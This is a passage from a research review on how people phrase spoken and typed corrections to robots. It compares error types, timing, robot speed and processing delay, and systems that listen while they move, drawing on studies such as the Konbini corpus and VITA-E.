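This is the closest available comparison of after-the-fact and live language, and the result is encouraging. When annotators chose the actions themselves, their commands closely resembled live ones on all three measures. But the measures are broad and leave out length, hesitations and word choice. The comparison also covers commands in general, and corrections differ from these labels because they describe what the robot should have done rather than what it did.

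In another test from the same work, operators who had to fix their whole list of commands in advance gave 6.5 on average and reached the goal in 25% of trials. When they could respond to what the arm did, they gave 15 and reached it in 85%. Blocks slide unpredictably when an arm pushes them, so more than half of the live commands may have been responses to events nobody could have planned for, and scripts written beforehand leave out such commands.

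### Typed and spoken words compared

Nobody seems to have asked the same people to correct a moving robot both aloud and in writing, or both live and after a replay. The nearest evidence on typing is *Presentation and Analysis of a Multimodal Dataset for Grounded Language Learning* (Jenkins, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2020), in which people described household objects.

They expected spoken descriptions to be longer, because talking takes less effort than typing. Across 4,059 descriptions of each kind, speech averaged 8.72 words and typing 8.38, which is not a significant difference. Spoken descriptions varied more in length, with a standard deviation of 8.0 words against 5.1. People said more than they typed about a measuring tape or a syringe, and less about a banana or a spoon. Speech also contained more fillers, including 166 uses of "like".

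The two groups mentioned colours, shapes and object names about equally often. This is some evidence that typed data can show which properties people name, at least when they aren't in a hurry.

Other evidence seems to contradict the result on length, but the instructions probably affected length more than the choice between speech and typing did. *Jointly Discovering Visual Objects and Spoken Words from Raw Sensory Input* (2018) reports that spoken descriptions of photographs are generally longer than the typed captions in other datasets. *Visually grounded models of spoken language* (2021) reports that the English recordings average 19.3 words and 9.5 seconds. Those speakers had to describe the main objects in several sentences, while Jenkins and colleagues asked their typists for one or two short ones.

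Neither task had a deadline. At two words per second, the rate of the photograph descriptions, a sentence of 8.7 words takes more than four seconds to say, and by then the cup may have reached the laptop. In *Consequences and Factors of Stylistic Differences in Human-Robot Dialogue* (2018), instructions to a navigating robot averaged 7.3 words and ranged from one word ("stop") to 59. Corrections are probably shorter than this average, since the robot has already been given the task.

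Transcription adds errors of its own. When Jenkins and colleagues checked 100 automatic transcripts, 63 were perfect and 13 were unusable. One transcript turned "There is a white coffee mug" into "Arizona white coffee mug". A robot that works well with typed corrections may do worse with speech, even if people choose the same words.

Staging can change the wording too. In *Distill* (2026), people gave robots instructions in either a structured or an open-ended study. Instructions averaged 38 tokens (words or parts of words) in the structured study and 28 in the open-ended one, although lengths varied widely in both. People in the structured study were also significantly more likely to use words such as "then" and "next". These instructions were plans rather than corrections, but they suggest that people use more orderly language when the task is more structured.

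Corrections written by language models, like those in Park and colleagues' study, are likely to be too precise. *Robots Ask the Way* (2026) compared model-written directions with those of 20 people who helped a robot find someone. The people said things like "I met him 10 seconds ago", while the model wrote that the person had been about three metres ahead and slightly to the left.

A direct test would need only one robot and a set of recorded mistakes. Two groups would speak, one while the arm moved and one after it had finished, and two others would type at the same points. If the spoken remarks named the laptop much more often after the movement than during it, replays would overstate how often people say what they care about. If the rate differed between speaking and typing instead, typing would be the cause.

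### What each kind of data can be trusted for

Live speech about unplanned mistakes is the only good evidence of how often people correct a robot, how soon they speak and how they sound.

Corrections typed live can show what people notice and what they ask for next. They are weak evidence of when people would speak and how brief they would be, because people can't react as fast by typing as by speaking.

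Planned mistakes help researchers compare how different people respond to the same problem, such as telling one blank block from another. Researchers can learn little from them about how often people make corrections and, if the robot accepts every attempt, nothing about what people do when a correction fails.

Corrections written after a replay are fair evidence of which objects and properties people can name when they have time to think, but they don't reliably indicate how often people would name them while the arm is still moving.

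Phrases from researchers, templates or language models can test whether a robot understands a given sentence, but they are not evidence that anyone would say it.

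## How the wording changes with the kind of failure

When a robot turns the wrong way, someone watching might say "no, the other way". When it doesn't turn at all, they may just repeat "turn left", and when it turns but stops too soon, "more" is often enough. If these patterns are reliable, a robot could tell roughly what went wrong from the first word or two.

The best evidence comes from Raux and Nakano's Konbini corpus, recorded in a virtual convenience store. The speakers acted as the shop's managers, and a person controlled the robot clerk, so the robot's mistakes were made by a human.

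### Failing to act, acting wrongly and not doing enough

Raux and Nakano sort mistakes by comparing what the robot did with what the speaker wanted.

An omission error is a failure to respond. In one recording, the manager said "to your right" and the clerk didn't turn right. The manager repeated this, tried "turn to your right", and ended with "stop and... ah too late".

A commission error is an action that conflicts with what the speaker expects. For example, one manager had got as far as "keep on going straight and then uh" when the clerk turned right. The manager said "no no" and then "the other way".

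A degree error is the right action in the wrong amount. After "turn slightly right", one clerk didn't turn far enough, and the manager said "more right" three times. Only actions that vary in amount can have degree errors. Raux and Nakano treat opening a door, for example, as something that either happens or doesn't.

These classes describe what the speaker sees, while the four failure modes in the CorrectVLA study describe causes inside the robot. A robot that reaches for the wrong bowl makes a commission error whether it misread the instruction or misidentified the bowl, and the person will probably say "no" either way.

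The 826 corrections were spread fairly evenly, with 298 for omission, 277 for commission and 251 for degree. Together with the 5,303 other remarks, they add up to 6,129, which is 41 short of the printed total of 6,170. That gap is too small to change the overall pattern.

Differences between speakers matter more. One manager made 79 of the 277 commission corrections, so more than a quarter of the evidence on these corrections comes from one person. That manager may have had a partner who often made mistakes, or may have objected to things that others let pass. Two managers made no degree corrections.

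### What people repeat and which words they choose

The table below compares the three kinds of correction with the managers' other remarks. Pitch and loudness are given in standard deviations above each speaker's own average.

| | Not a correction | Omission | Commission | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats of the manager's last remark | 6.4% | 45.6% | 22.5% | 43.4% |
| Seconds since the clerk last began a movement | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
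| Seconds since the clerk last ended a movement | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Average pitch | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Average loudness | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | −0.20 |

Nearly half of the omission corrections repeated the manager's previous remark word for word, which makes sense because the original instruction still applies if the clerk hasn't responded. Degree corrections, such as "more right", were almost as repetitive. People more often said something new after a commission error, when the old words had already failed once. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review, also lists repetition, exaggerated pronunciation and silence among the signs of error in spoken dialogue with robots.

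Repetition is weaker evidence of a robot error than the percentages suggest, because ordinary remarks are much more common than corrections. The figures imply about 650 exact repeats. Roughly 340 weren't corrections, 136 corrected an omission, 109 a degree error and 62 a commission error. When a robot hears the same sentence twice, there is therefore about an even chance that it has made an error, and the repetition alone doesn't show which kind.

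Some single words are more informative. Raux and Nakano checked all 804 words the managers used to see which best indicated the type of remark. This table shows how often a remark containing each word fell into each class.

| Word | Not a correction | Omission | Commission | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "more" | 41% | 1% | 2% | 56% |
| "no" | 55% | 4% | 33% | 7% |
| "don't" | 59% | 1% | 33% | 7% |
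| "way" | 49% | 5% | 42% | 4% |
| "left" | 65% | 18% | 7% | 10% |
| "okay" | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

"More" is the clearest sign of a degree correction. "No", "don't" and "way" (presumably from phrases like "the other way") point to commission errors. But more than half of the remarks with "no" weren't corrections of an action. For instance, managers could say it to answer a question.

"Stop" isn't among the ten most informative words. Managers probably also used it as an ordinary instruction when the clerk had reached the right place.

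No word is distinctive of omission corrections. The best candidates are "left", "turn" and "right", but these are also used in ordinary instructions, and each indicates an omission less than a fifth of the time. To recognise this kind of correction, a robot has to keep track of what the person asked for and detect that it hasn't done it. The transcript of the correction alone won't help much, which supports the view that the wording carries only part of the message.

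### When the correction comes and how it sounds

Managers corrected wrong actions (commission corrections) soon after the clerk began to move. As time passed after a movement, the chance that a remark was a commission correction fell sharply, the chance of a degree correction fell less sharply, and the chance of an omission correction stayed about the same. Raux and Nakano compare omission corrections to a time-out, since people make them after waiting for something that doesn't happen.

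The delays in the table are somewhat too long for the quickest speakers. Raux and Nakano assumed that nobody could react to a movement in less than a second, so they ignored any movement that began or ended within a second of the remark. If someone objected after 0.8 seconds, they measured the delay from an earlier movement.

Commission corrections were the highest in pitch and the loudest on average, while degree corrections were quieter even than ordinary remarks. Raux and Nakano suggest that a wrong turn surprises or frustrates the speaker, while a turn that stops short disappoints them less, but they didn't measure emotions. In *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) asked people how they felt after a talking hospital supply cart failed in one of four ways. Frustration was most common when the cart answered late. When it directed people to the wrong drawer, they more often reported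 confusion or annoyance. The cart only spoke and lit up its drawers, and the researchers analysed the participants' emotions but not their wording. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that frustration explains why commission corrections were louder.

All these differences between the classes were statistically significant, but the test treated every remark as independent even though thousands of them came from just 18 people. The paper also gives averages without any measure of how widely individual remarks vary. Commission corrections had an average pitch of 0.28, against −0.03 for other remarks, but the two groups could still mostly overlap.

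The speech recogniser was least confident about commission corrections. Even when it used a separate language model trained on each class, its average confidence was 25.7 for commission corrections, compared with 30.0 for omission and 32.6 for degree corrections. The recogniser was a 2010-era system, and a modern one would do much better, but the remarks that most urgently call for a stop may still be harder to recognise than others.

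### Correcting a "robot" that sorts laundry

The convenience-store recordings are mostly about walking and turning. Barnard and colleagues studied a task closer to manipulation, though again without a real robot. The researchers told 42 people they would be training a robot to sort laundry. A professional actor in mirrored sunglasses played the robot, which several participants named Laundrobot. Participants had to get twelve items of clothing into four baskets. The instructions marked the baskets with symbols, so people had to find their own words for them.

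The actor made no deliberate mistakes with 16 participants. With the other 26, the actor made mistakes with the same six items, most often by dropping an item in the wrong basket. With half of these participants, the actor then waited for them to return the item to the starting point and repeat the instruction. With the other half, the actor retrieved the item once the participant pointed out the mistake.

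The two error modes therefore differ in what happens after a mistake, not in the kind of mistake, so the study can't show how wording varies between error classes. It does include examples of how people correct a commission error. One participant first repeated an instruction more loudly and in more detail, saying "in the basket on your right hand side that is nearest to you" and "not the one far from you". Another switched to more precise spatial directions, including an angle ("directly in front of that one 45 degrees").

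These corrections are much longer than "no no, the other way". The clerk in the shop could turn round, and left and right were the obvious alternatives. The laundry participants had to distinguish one basket from three others after the item had landed. In the mode where the actor didn't help, one person laughed, said "no", picked up the item and then politely asked for the right basket. The correction was one word, followed by a new instruction. A robot's ability to undo its own mistake may therefore affect the length of a correction as much as the mistake does.

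People also spoke before a mistake was complete. One participant saw that the actor was about to drop an item in the wrong basket and said "No, not that one". The participant didn't need to name the basket or give a direction, because the actor's movement showed which basket "that one" meant.

Barnard and colleagues also report that some people seemed to take the blame. One said "I'm sorry" and asked, laughing, if the robot could please take the item out of that basket. Participants said "sorry" 31 times on items with an error and 15 times on items without one. For "please", the counts were 420 and 244. Participants had to make more requests after an error, so they may not have used "please" more often per request. The researchers also report that such words were more common when the actor refused to help, but give no separate figures.

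Reactions also seemed to fade. After the actor's first mistake, one participant laughed, bent forward and smiled. After the fourth, the same person only smiled and said "ok". This is an example, as are the louder and more detailed repetitions and the early "No, not that one". The paper doesn't report how many participants reacted in these ways, so the word counts are the only indication of frequency.

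### When the speaker made the mistake

Sometimes the robot follows an instruction correctly, but the person gave the wrong one. Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022), in *Do this instead*, built robots that could handle corrections to such instructions. In one demonstration, a person sends a wheeled robot to the "Beta desk" and then says "Actually, go to the Alpha desk." The second instruction is still an action correction, even though the robot has made no error.

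Without the opening "actually", the robot would treat the second sentence as its next task and visit both desks. Linguists call such words editing terms. The researchers took a list of them from an earlier collection of problem-solving conversations, in which speakers abandoned a sentence and started again 671 times. They kept eleven terms, including "no", "sorry", "wait", "oops", "I mean" and "actually".

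When the robot hears one of these terms, it goes through several steps:

1. It checks whether the new sentence resembles the speaker's previous one. This prevents it from treating "Wait for me to give you the block" as a correction.
2. It stops what it is doing.
3. It fills in anything the speaker left out. After "Retrieve the block from the Alpha desk", the correction "Actually, use the Beta desk" names only a place, so the robot swaps the places and keeps the block.
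4. It compares the present state of the world with the new goal, undoes anything that conflicts, and makes a new plan.

In another demonstration, a robot arm is preparing meal three and has put a soda on the plate when the person says, "Deliver a meal number one instead." Meal one has no soda, so the arm removes it and then starts on the peaches, cereal and milk. The method assumes the robot can reverse its actions, but it can't reverse breaking a glass or spilling coffee.

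The researchers then tested whether people would interpret such corrections as the system did. Thirty people online read short instructions and clicked on a picture to show what they would do. Their choices matched the system's in 997 of 1,080 cases, or 92%. Agreement was 99% for choosing tools, 97% for going to a named place and 95% for choosing blocks, but 79% for relative movements, such as "Move down" followed by "Move up instead", where the reader has to decide whether to cancel the first movement before making the second.

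These figures show how people understand corrections, not which corrections they make. Participants read sentences that the researchers had written, and at least seven of the prompts contained no correction, which makes high agreement easier to reach. The weak result for relative movements still suggests that even human listeners disagree about what "up instead" means.

"No" can begin a correction of the robot's mistake or the speaker's own, so a robot can't tell from the word alone who was wrong. It should stop in either case, because the person wants the current action to end, but the difference matters a great deal for learning. A robot that treats "actually, the Alpha desk" as criticism may learn to avoid the Beta desk, even though going there was the right response to the first instruction.

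The correction itself can also be wrong, a problem that Thierauf and colleagues left open. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) describes a system that checks a correction against what it can observe before accepting it. So far this work involves agents in text-based environments, where waiting to check is presumably safer than it would be for a moving robot arm.

### Errors that nobody corrects

The kind of failure also seems to affect whether people speak to the robot at all. Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, examined 578 error situations with robots that served drinks, assembled toys, asked for directions or learned a task. They separated technical failures, such as dropping an object, from violations of social norms, such as asking for an order the customer has already given.

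When the robot broke a social norm, people said more to it about the task and repeated themselves more, partly because a robot that asks the same question again invites another answer. During technical failures, such as dropping an object, they laughed more, looked at the experimenter more and commented more to other people in their group. They tended to talk about the robot instead of to it.

The coders marked only 20 of 947 stretches of speech as corrections. That number depends heavily on the definition of a correction, since the coders put sentences that moved the task forward in a separate category. Raux and Nakano would have counted some repeated instructions as omission corrections.

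A robot that made coffee in a university hallway drew even less speech. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, recorded 43 errors, such as brewing without a coffee capsule. People reacted visibly or audibly to all but one. They spoke after about half of the errors, but spoke to the robot after only 14%. They physically helped it after 44%. The robot took orders on a touch screen and couldn't hold a conversation, so people had little reason to address it.

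People often made informative remarks to one another. One group said "Oh no", then "He dropped the K cup", and then predicted that the machine wouldn't brew. A robot could learn a lot from overhearing remarks like this, but they are neither instructions nor requests to stop.

Conversations with robots show a similar gap between errors and objections. In *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) released data from 101 conversations in which 42 people talked to a social robot or a voice assistant. The recordings contain 414 robot errors, such as interrupting the user or failing to answer, and 224 occasions when the user broke in, by word or gesture, to correct the robot. According to the paper, users didn't react to every error. Some interruptions also came when the robot was working as its designers intended, so dividing 224 by 414 doesn't give the share of errors that users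 corrected.

In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025), 40 participants each had six scripted conversations with a robot about recipes and pressed a button after each exchange to say whether the robot had made a mistake. They flagged 27.2% of about 2,600 exchanges. When 17 other people watched silent clips of the participants, they spotted only half of the flagged mistakes, and a computer model did no better than chance. This suggests that people can notice a mistake without showing it clearly on their faces, though the button may have given them less reason to show their feelings. Because the clips were silent, the results aren't evidence about wording.

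Both sets of data come from conversation, where an error rarely endangers anything. People may speak up more often when a robot arm is about to knock over a glass, but they may also grab the glass.

### Whether a robot can stop at "no"

Raux and Nakano suggest that a robot could stop as soon as it detects a commission correction, before it understands the details. This would be faster than the method of Thierauf and colleagues, which stops the robot only after analysing the new sentence.

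Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on the probability that the robot is doing the wrong thing and on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a remark is a commission correction, W the cost of continuing a wrong movement, and S the cost of a needless stop. The robot should stop if:

p · W > (1 − p) · S

So W must be at least (1 − p) / p times as large as S. This table applies the formula to the convenience-store figures.

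| What the robot has heard | Chance of a commission correction | How many times worse W must be than S |
|---|---|---|
| Any remark | 4.5% | 21 |
| An exact repeat | 10% | 9 |
| "Left" | 7% | 13 |
| "No" | 33% | 2 |
| "More" | 2% | 49 |

In many situations, "no" is enough to justify a brief pause. An arm carrying coffee does little harm if it stops unnecessarily for half a second, and tipping the cup over a laptop would be far more than twice as bad as that needless stop. But "no" alone doesn't justify reversing the movement or undoing finished work, because two times out of three the robot would be undoing something the speaker hadn't called wrong. In some settings even a pause does harm. For example, a sudden stop can spill the coffee, so slowing down may be safer.

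The robot shouldn't stop for every remark that sounds like a correction. About 30% of the corrections in the shop were degree corrections, most of which presumably asked for more of the current movement. Stopping at "more" would do the opposite of what the person wanted. The robot usually can't use omission corrections to trigger a fast stop either, because they sound like ordinary instructions until it compares them with what it has done.

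A robot could improve on these odds by taking its own recent actions into account. A "no" just after it begins a turn is more likely to be a correction than one that follows its own question. Raux and Nakano point out that the robot has the timing information before the person speaks, so it could prepare for the most likely kind of correction. However, they tested each clue separately and didn't build a detector that combined them.

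Combining clues doesn't guarantee good results. The basic detector that Cao and colleagues supplied with their data used faces, voices and words together. In 20 test conversations, it caught 29% of users' corrective interruptions and raised 97 false alarms. The task was harder in one respect, because a talking robot makes no wrong turn to help explain a "no". Two research teams later did better. In the follow-up competition, *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026), researchers also tried to detect people's reactions before a failure, which would give a robot more time.

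The figures for "no" also don't show how many commission corrections contain the word, which a designer would need to know. If people often say "left!" or "the other one" instead, a robot that waits for "no" will miss those corrections. The rate probably varies between people as much as the corrections themselves did.

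## How robot speed and delay affect when people speak and how much they say

A robot keeps moving while someone notices a problem, speaks and waits for the software to respond. The distance it covers in that time is:

distance = speed × (reaction time + speaking time + processing time)

Suppose an arm is sliding a plate towards a cup. One person says "stop" and another says "a little to the left of the cup". *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average processing time of 1.7 seconds for BRIDGE, a system that lets people adjust an assistive robot by voice. The table below uses that time, and takes BRIDGE's speed limit of 10 centimetres per second as the slower speed. The other inputs are assumptions: a faster speed of 50 centimetres per second, one second to notice the problem and start speaking, half a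 second to say "stop" and two seconds to say the longer phrase.

| Remark | Total time | Distance at 10 cm/s | Distance at 50 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | 3.2 s | 32 cm | 160 cm |
| "A little to the left of the cup" | 4.7 s | 47 cm | 235 cm |

With the longer remark, the robot travels an extra 15 centimetres at the slower speed and an extra 75 at the faster one. One second is probably an optimistic reaction time, since the average delays in the convenience-store recordings were over two seconds.

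Robot speed and processing delay should affect people's remarks differently. A faster robot travels further during each extra word, so people have more reason to be brief. During the processing delay, the robot travels the same distance whether the remark was short or long, so the delay gives people a reason to speak earlier but not to use fewer words.

A long delay could even favour longer remarks. Someone who says "left", watches the result and then speaks again needs 3.2 seconds per round with these figures. If the plate will reach the cup in six seconds, they have time for only one full round, so a complete description may work better. With a processing time of 0.2 seconds, a round takes 1.7 seconds and they have time for three.

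BRIDGE avoids part of the problem by pausing the robot while the software plans, once it has received the whole remark. If we ignore transcription time, the distances at 10 centimetres per second fall to 15 and 30 centimetres. A robot that paused at the first sound of a voice would travel 10 centimetres in either case, so people could talk for as long as they liked. But it would also pause for praise, questions and conversation with other people.

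### Speaking before the robot has finished

People sometimes speak before a robot makes a mistake. In Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2008), *How people talk when teaching a robot*, people taught a robotic dinosaur one-to-one, without a script, as it chose toy buildings to knock down. They spoke before the dinosaur had finished its actions. The researchers divide what people said into three phases: direction before an action, guidance while the robot shows what it intends to do, and feedback after the action. For example, saying "Not that one" as the dinosaur turns towards the wrong building would be guidance.

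Guidance saves time only if the robot's movements show early enough what it is about to do. Suppose a person can tell that an arm is heading for the wrong place 20 centimetres before it gets there. At 10 centimetres per second, the person gets two seconds' warning, which reduces the arm's overshoot after "stop" from 32 centimetres to 12. At 50 centimetres per second, the person gets only 0.4 seconds' warning, and the arm still overshoots by 140 centimetres. A faster robot therefore gives people less warning and travels further while they speak.

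Early remarks also make learning harder, because a program that links each remark to the last completed action would apply "not that one" to the dinosaur's previous choice. Kim and colleagues also found that people's vocal reactions depended on how well the dinosaur had been doing, whereas many learning programs are designed as if the same action always gets the same feedback.

A robot's movements could help it recognise an early correction. Marge and colleagues point out that once a robot starts moving, people are more likely to say "stop", "wait" or "no" and less likely to say "pick", "lift" or "explain". They recommend that speech recognisers use this information.

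### Delay that looks like failure

A person who gets no response can't tell whether the robot missed the remark or is still working on it. Both happened with the simulated wheelchair in *Relational Interface for a Voice Controlled Wheelchair* (Tellex, 2005), a student project. After "take a right", the chair stopped for about two seconds to work out where to go, which added time to the trip but no distance.

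Failed recognition was more dangerous. In Tellex's example dialogue, the user says "stop" three times while the chair keeps moving. It gives a confused beep after the first attempt and a sad one after the third. When the user tries "whoa", the chair gives a happy beep and stops. Assuming each failed attempt takes two seconds and the chair moves at 50 centimetres per second, it travels three metres further because of the three failures.

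The dialogue illustrates how the system works and isn't a transcript from the user tests. Users might not have chosen the word "whoa" themselves. Tellex added it to the vocabulary as a backup because the recogniser had trouble with sounds such as the "s" in "stop". The repetition is more believable, since nearly half of the corrections people gave in the convenience store when the robot failed to act were exact repeats.

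Four people tried the chair, two with the beeps and two without. None of them used "take a right" successfully, which Tellex attributes to the two-second wait and to errors in the turning software. Two of them controlled the chair quite well with other commands, such as "turn right" and "turn around". This may mean that people give up on phrases that get slow or unreliable results, but an informal test with four people can't establish that.

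The beeps were a sensible idea because repeating a command helps if the robot missed it but can do harm if the robot is just slow. Someone who says "left" again after two seconds of silence may get two left turns, and "left-left-left-left!" can cause the same problem.

BRIDGE pauses after each remark from the user, then replies aloud to confirm the change or ask a question. Eighteen people aged 74 to 90 used it for scratching, feeding and washing. They were more confident that the robot had understood them when it replied than when it changed its movements silently. They also tried a version that paused when they spoke but then carried on as before. In the scratching task, which had a visible target, they noticed that nothing had changed. In the washing task, where they were adjusting the pressure, they rated this version about as successful as the real one, and some said they felt a change.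 If a robot pauses when spoken to, people may therefore stop correcting it even though it is still doing the wrong thing.

Robots can also reduce speaking time by inferring what a short remark leaves out. In *Spatial Routines for a Simulated Speech-Controlled Vehicle* (Tellex and Roy, 2006), six people directed a human driver through a simulated maze. Many of their instructions amounted to "left", "right" or "straight", and the driver had to judge from the surroundings where to go. Similarly, when the vehicle that Tellex and Roy built is in a corridor and the user says "go right", it drives to the next junction before turning, so the user doesn't have to mention the junction.

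### Reacting to tone before the words are clear

A system can also save time by acting before it recognises the words. *Design for a System able to use Time-Critical Spoken Advice* (Soeda and Ward, 2001) describes a system intended to respond in under a second. The system extracts the prosody of the person's advice and uses it to bias its choice of next action.

"Bias" here means that tone shifts the balance between actions the system is already considering. In an invented example, a robot scores continuing at 5, slowing down at 4 and stopping at 2, so it continues. If an urgent tone takes 2 points off continuing, the robot slows down. The same tone might make no difference on a clear path, where continuing scores 9. A robot could use an unreliable signal in this way without letting that signal alone determine what it does.

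If software could detect urgency 0.3 seconds after the person began speaking, an arm moving at 10 centimetres per second would travel 13 centimetres before reacting, compared with 32 for "stop" in the table. The robot could then use the words to decide what to do next. But people differ in how they sound when they object, as the "yes" and "no" experiments showed, so the robot would react quickly to only some of them.

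### What experiments have measured

Nobody seems to have varied a robot's speed or response delay and measured how people's spoken corrections changed. The closest experiment concerns conversation. Inoue, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots*, put a small humanoid robot in a Japanese shopping mall to give visitors directions. It took an average of 2.14 seconds to reply on one day and 1.15 seconds on another, when it used software that predicts when a speaker is about to finish.

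Visitors answered the faster robot slightly sooner than the slower one, after 2.35 seconds instead of 2.61, and rated the conversation as smoother. But they didn't talk significantly more or less. On average, they made 6.00 remarks with the faster robot and 5.67 with the slower one, and rephrased themselves 0.55 and 0.65 times, respectively.

This is some evidence that a second's delay affects when people speak more than how much they say. It is weak evidence about corrections, because nothing was about to break and the visitors couldn't interrupt the robot, whose microphone was off while it spoke. The researchers also didn't measure the length of remarks, and each system ran on a different day, so the visitors may have differed between systems.

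Researchers should vary robot speed and delay separately because people may respond to them differently. *Effects of Onset Latency and Robot Speed Delays on Mimicry-Control Teleoperation* (Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher, 2020) compared robots that started late with robots that moved slowly. Operators quickly found ways to cope with slow movement but not with a late start. They were controlling the robot with their own movements, so the result may not apply to speech. Still, a person can watch a slow robot's progress but has no movement to judge until a delayed robot starts.

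To study corrections, researchers could send a mobile robot towards a fake vase and ask people to keep it safe by voice. Speed is hard to isolate because a faster robot normally leaves less time before a collision. Three conditions would separate the two:

| Speed | Starting distance | Time before collision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm/s | 1 m | 5 s |
| 1 m/s | 5 m | 5 s |
| 1 m/s | 1 m | 1 s |

If remarks were shorter only in the third condition, the cause would be lack of time. If they were also shorter in the second, speed itself would matter, perhaps because a fast robot looks more alarming. The researchers could run each condition with a response delay of 0.2 seconds and again with 2 seconds. They would record when people started speaking, how many words they used, whether they repeated themselves and whether they named a direction or the vase. In half the trials, the robot would beep as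 soon as it heard a remark. Comparing these with the other trials would show how often people repeated themselves because they doubted the robot had heard them.

### Robots that listen while they move

Marge and colleagues attribute the slow pace of most talking robots mainly to their design. A component that waits for a complete remark is easier to build than one that updates its interpretation as the person speaks. Several newer systems listen continuously while the robot acts.

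*VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs two copies of the same model. The active copy controls the robot while the standby copy listens. When someone says "stop", the standby copy produces a halt marker, interrupts the active copy's loop of movements and sends the robot a final command to stop. If the person asks a question instead, the standby copy answers it while the robot keeps working. If the person requests a different task, the standby copy takes over, and the arm retraces its movements to its starting position before beginning the new task.

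On a real humanoid robot, VITA-E stopped in all 30 emergency-stop trials and let people interrupt its speech in all 30 speech-interruption trials. It switched tasks in 28 of 30 task-switching trials. In the other two, it treated the new command as conversation and only gave a spoken reply.

These are good results, but 30 trials are too few to show that an emergency stop is safe. A robot that missed one "stop" in 20 would have about a one-in-five chance of passing 30 trials in a row. The paper also doesn't report how long the robot took to stop, only that the robot's spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average. If stopping took as long, an arm moving at 10 centimetres per second would travel 38 centimetres, including the reaction and speaking times assumed earlier. Stopping may well be faster, since the halt marker comes before the reply.

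The training data also differ from real corrections. Liu and colleagues inserted commands such as "Stop!" at random points in recordings of the robot at work, whereas people usually speak up because something has started to go wrong. The tests covered stopping and changing tasks, but not adjusting a movement. Going back to the starting position makes sense after "put the toy away instead", but after "a bit more" it would undo the movement the person wanted to extend.

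ELLSA (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act*) is a single model that takes in speech and images and produces speech and movement at the same time. It is trained to cancel an action when someone interrupts with a phrase such as "Pause here" or "Hold it right there". The model works in one-second blocks, so if a word ends just after a block begins, the model may not be able to use it until almost a second later. In that time, an arm moving at 50 centimetres per second would travel nearly 50 centimetres.

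*Voice Agents* (2026) describes DuplexSLA, which works in steps of only 0.16 seconds and labels remarks as interruptions or encouragement while the person is still talking. A robot would need to make that distinction to keep going after someone quietly says "nice". However, DuplexSLA's actions are calls to other software rather than robot movements. A system that listens promptly may also still act slowly, as with one real-time voice model in the same paper that took its turn in 96% of test conversations but needed 6.89 seconds on average to complete a task.

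If robots become quicker, people may steer them as they would guide a driver into a parking space, with commands like "left, left, a bit more, stop." Operators of the block-pushing arm gave more than twice as many commands when they could respond to its movements as when they planned everything in advance. Steering this way would increase the share of corrections that name a movement, even if people cared about the same things as before.

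But a robot that stops at once also leaves time to explain, so people may add a reason after "stop" more often.

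## How experience with the robot changes corrections

Someone who has used a robot for a month will probably correct it differently from someone who has just started using it. With practice, people's corrections might become shorter as they learn which words are enough, or more elaborate as they learn how much the robot can understand.

The evidence is hard to compare because researchers call people "experts" for different reasons. A robotics student may have years of training but no experience with this arm, while a warehouse worker with no training may have worked beside it every day. Both will also have some belief about how good the arm is, which can change within minutes. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), "experts" and "novices" differ only in how much visual information the researchers gave them.

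### Practice with the same robot

The best evidence on the effects of practice comes from *Consequences and Factors of Stylistic Differences in Human-Robot Dialogue*. Twenty people each directed a robot in another building over three sessions. The first was training in an alley-like space, and the other two were 20-minute searches of a house-like space for things such as doorways and shovels. Participants had a list of the robot's abilities but no example commands.

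People's instructions to the robot averaged 6.1 words in training, 7.3 in the first search and 8.1 in the second. All three differences between sessions were statistically significant when each speaker was compared with themselves. After training, people also combined several requests in one instruction more often, as in "face your starting position and send a picture".

The researchers point out that the searches were harder than the training, which might explain the longer instructions. Difficulty can't easily explain the rise between the two searches, because their order varied from speaker to speaker. Still, a change of two words is small compared with the differences between speakers, whose averages ranged from 4 to 15 words per instruction, so a robot couldn't recognise a newcomer by instruction length alone.

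These figures cover every kind of instruction, not only corrections, and the method left speakers with little to correct. The sessions became the first two experiments in SCOUT. According to *Balancing Efficiency and Coverage in Human-Robot Dialogue Collection* (Marge, Bonial and colleagues, 2018), the hidden operators acted on an instruction only if it had a clear action and endpoint. If someone said "move forward", the robot stayed where it was and asked for a distance or an object. Many misunderstandings that would have caused a wrong movement in the convenience store therefore led to a question instead.

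*Exploring Variation of Natural Human Commands to a Robot* (Marge, Bonial and colleagues, 2017) analysed 858 instructions from the first ten speakers. An instruction was everything a speaker said before the robot replied. Only 29 instructions (3%) included an order to stop, and some of those may just have told the robot that it had gone far enough.

SCOUT contains many repairs, and annotators labelled the ones that answer a request for clarification. *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (Bonial, Lukin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. A speaker tells the robot to continue down the hallway "underneath the overhead light", but the robot has moved since it sent its last photo. It replies that it can't see a light and offers another photo. After looking at the new photo, the speaker tells the robot to keep moving forward "to the right of the red bucket", a landmark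 that both of them can see. Nobody seems to have checked whether repairs get shorter or longer between the first session and the third, although the labels should make that fairly easy.

The first ten speakers shifted toward landmarks as they gained experience with the robot. Eight of them had no experience of robotics research, and the other two had a year or less. In training, 27% of the references in their movement commands were to landmarks ("move to the desk"), and the rest were to distances or angles ("move forward 3 feet"). Landmarks rose to 30% in the first search and 36% in the second. The researchers think that people were becoming more comfortable with the robot. However, three of the ten used proportionally fewer landmarks in the second search than in the first.

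### What people believe the robot can do

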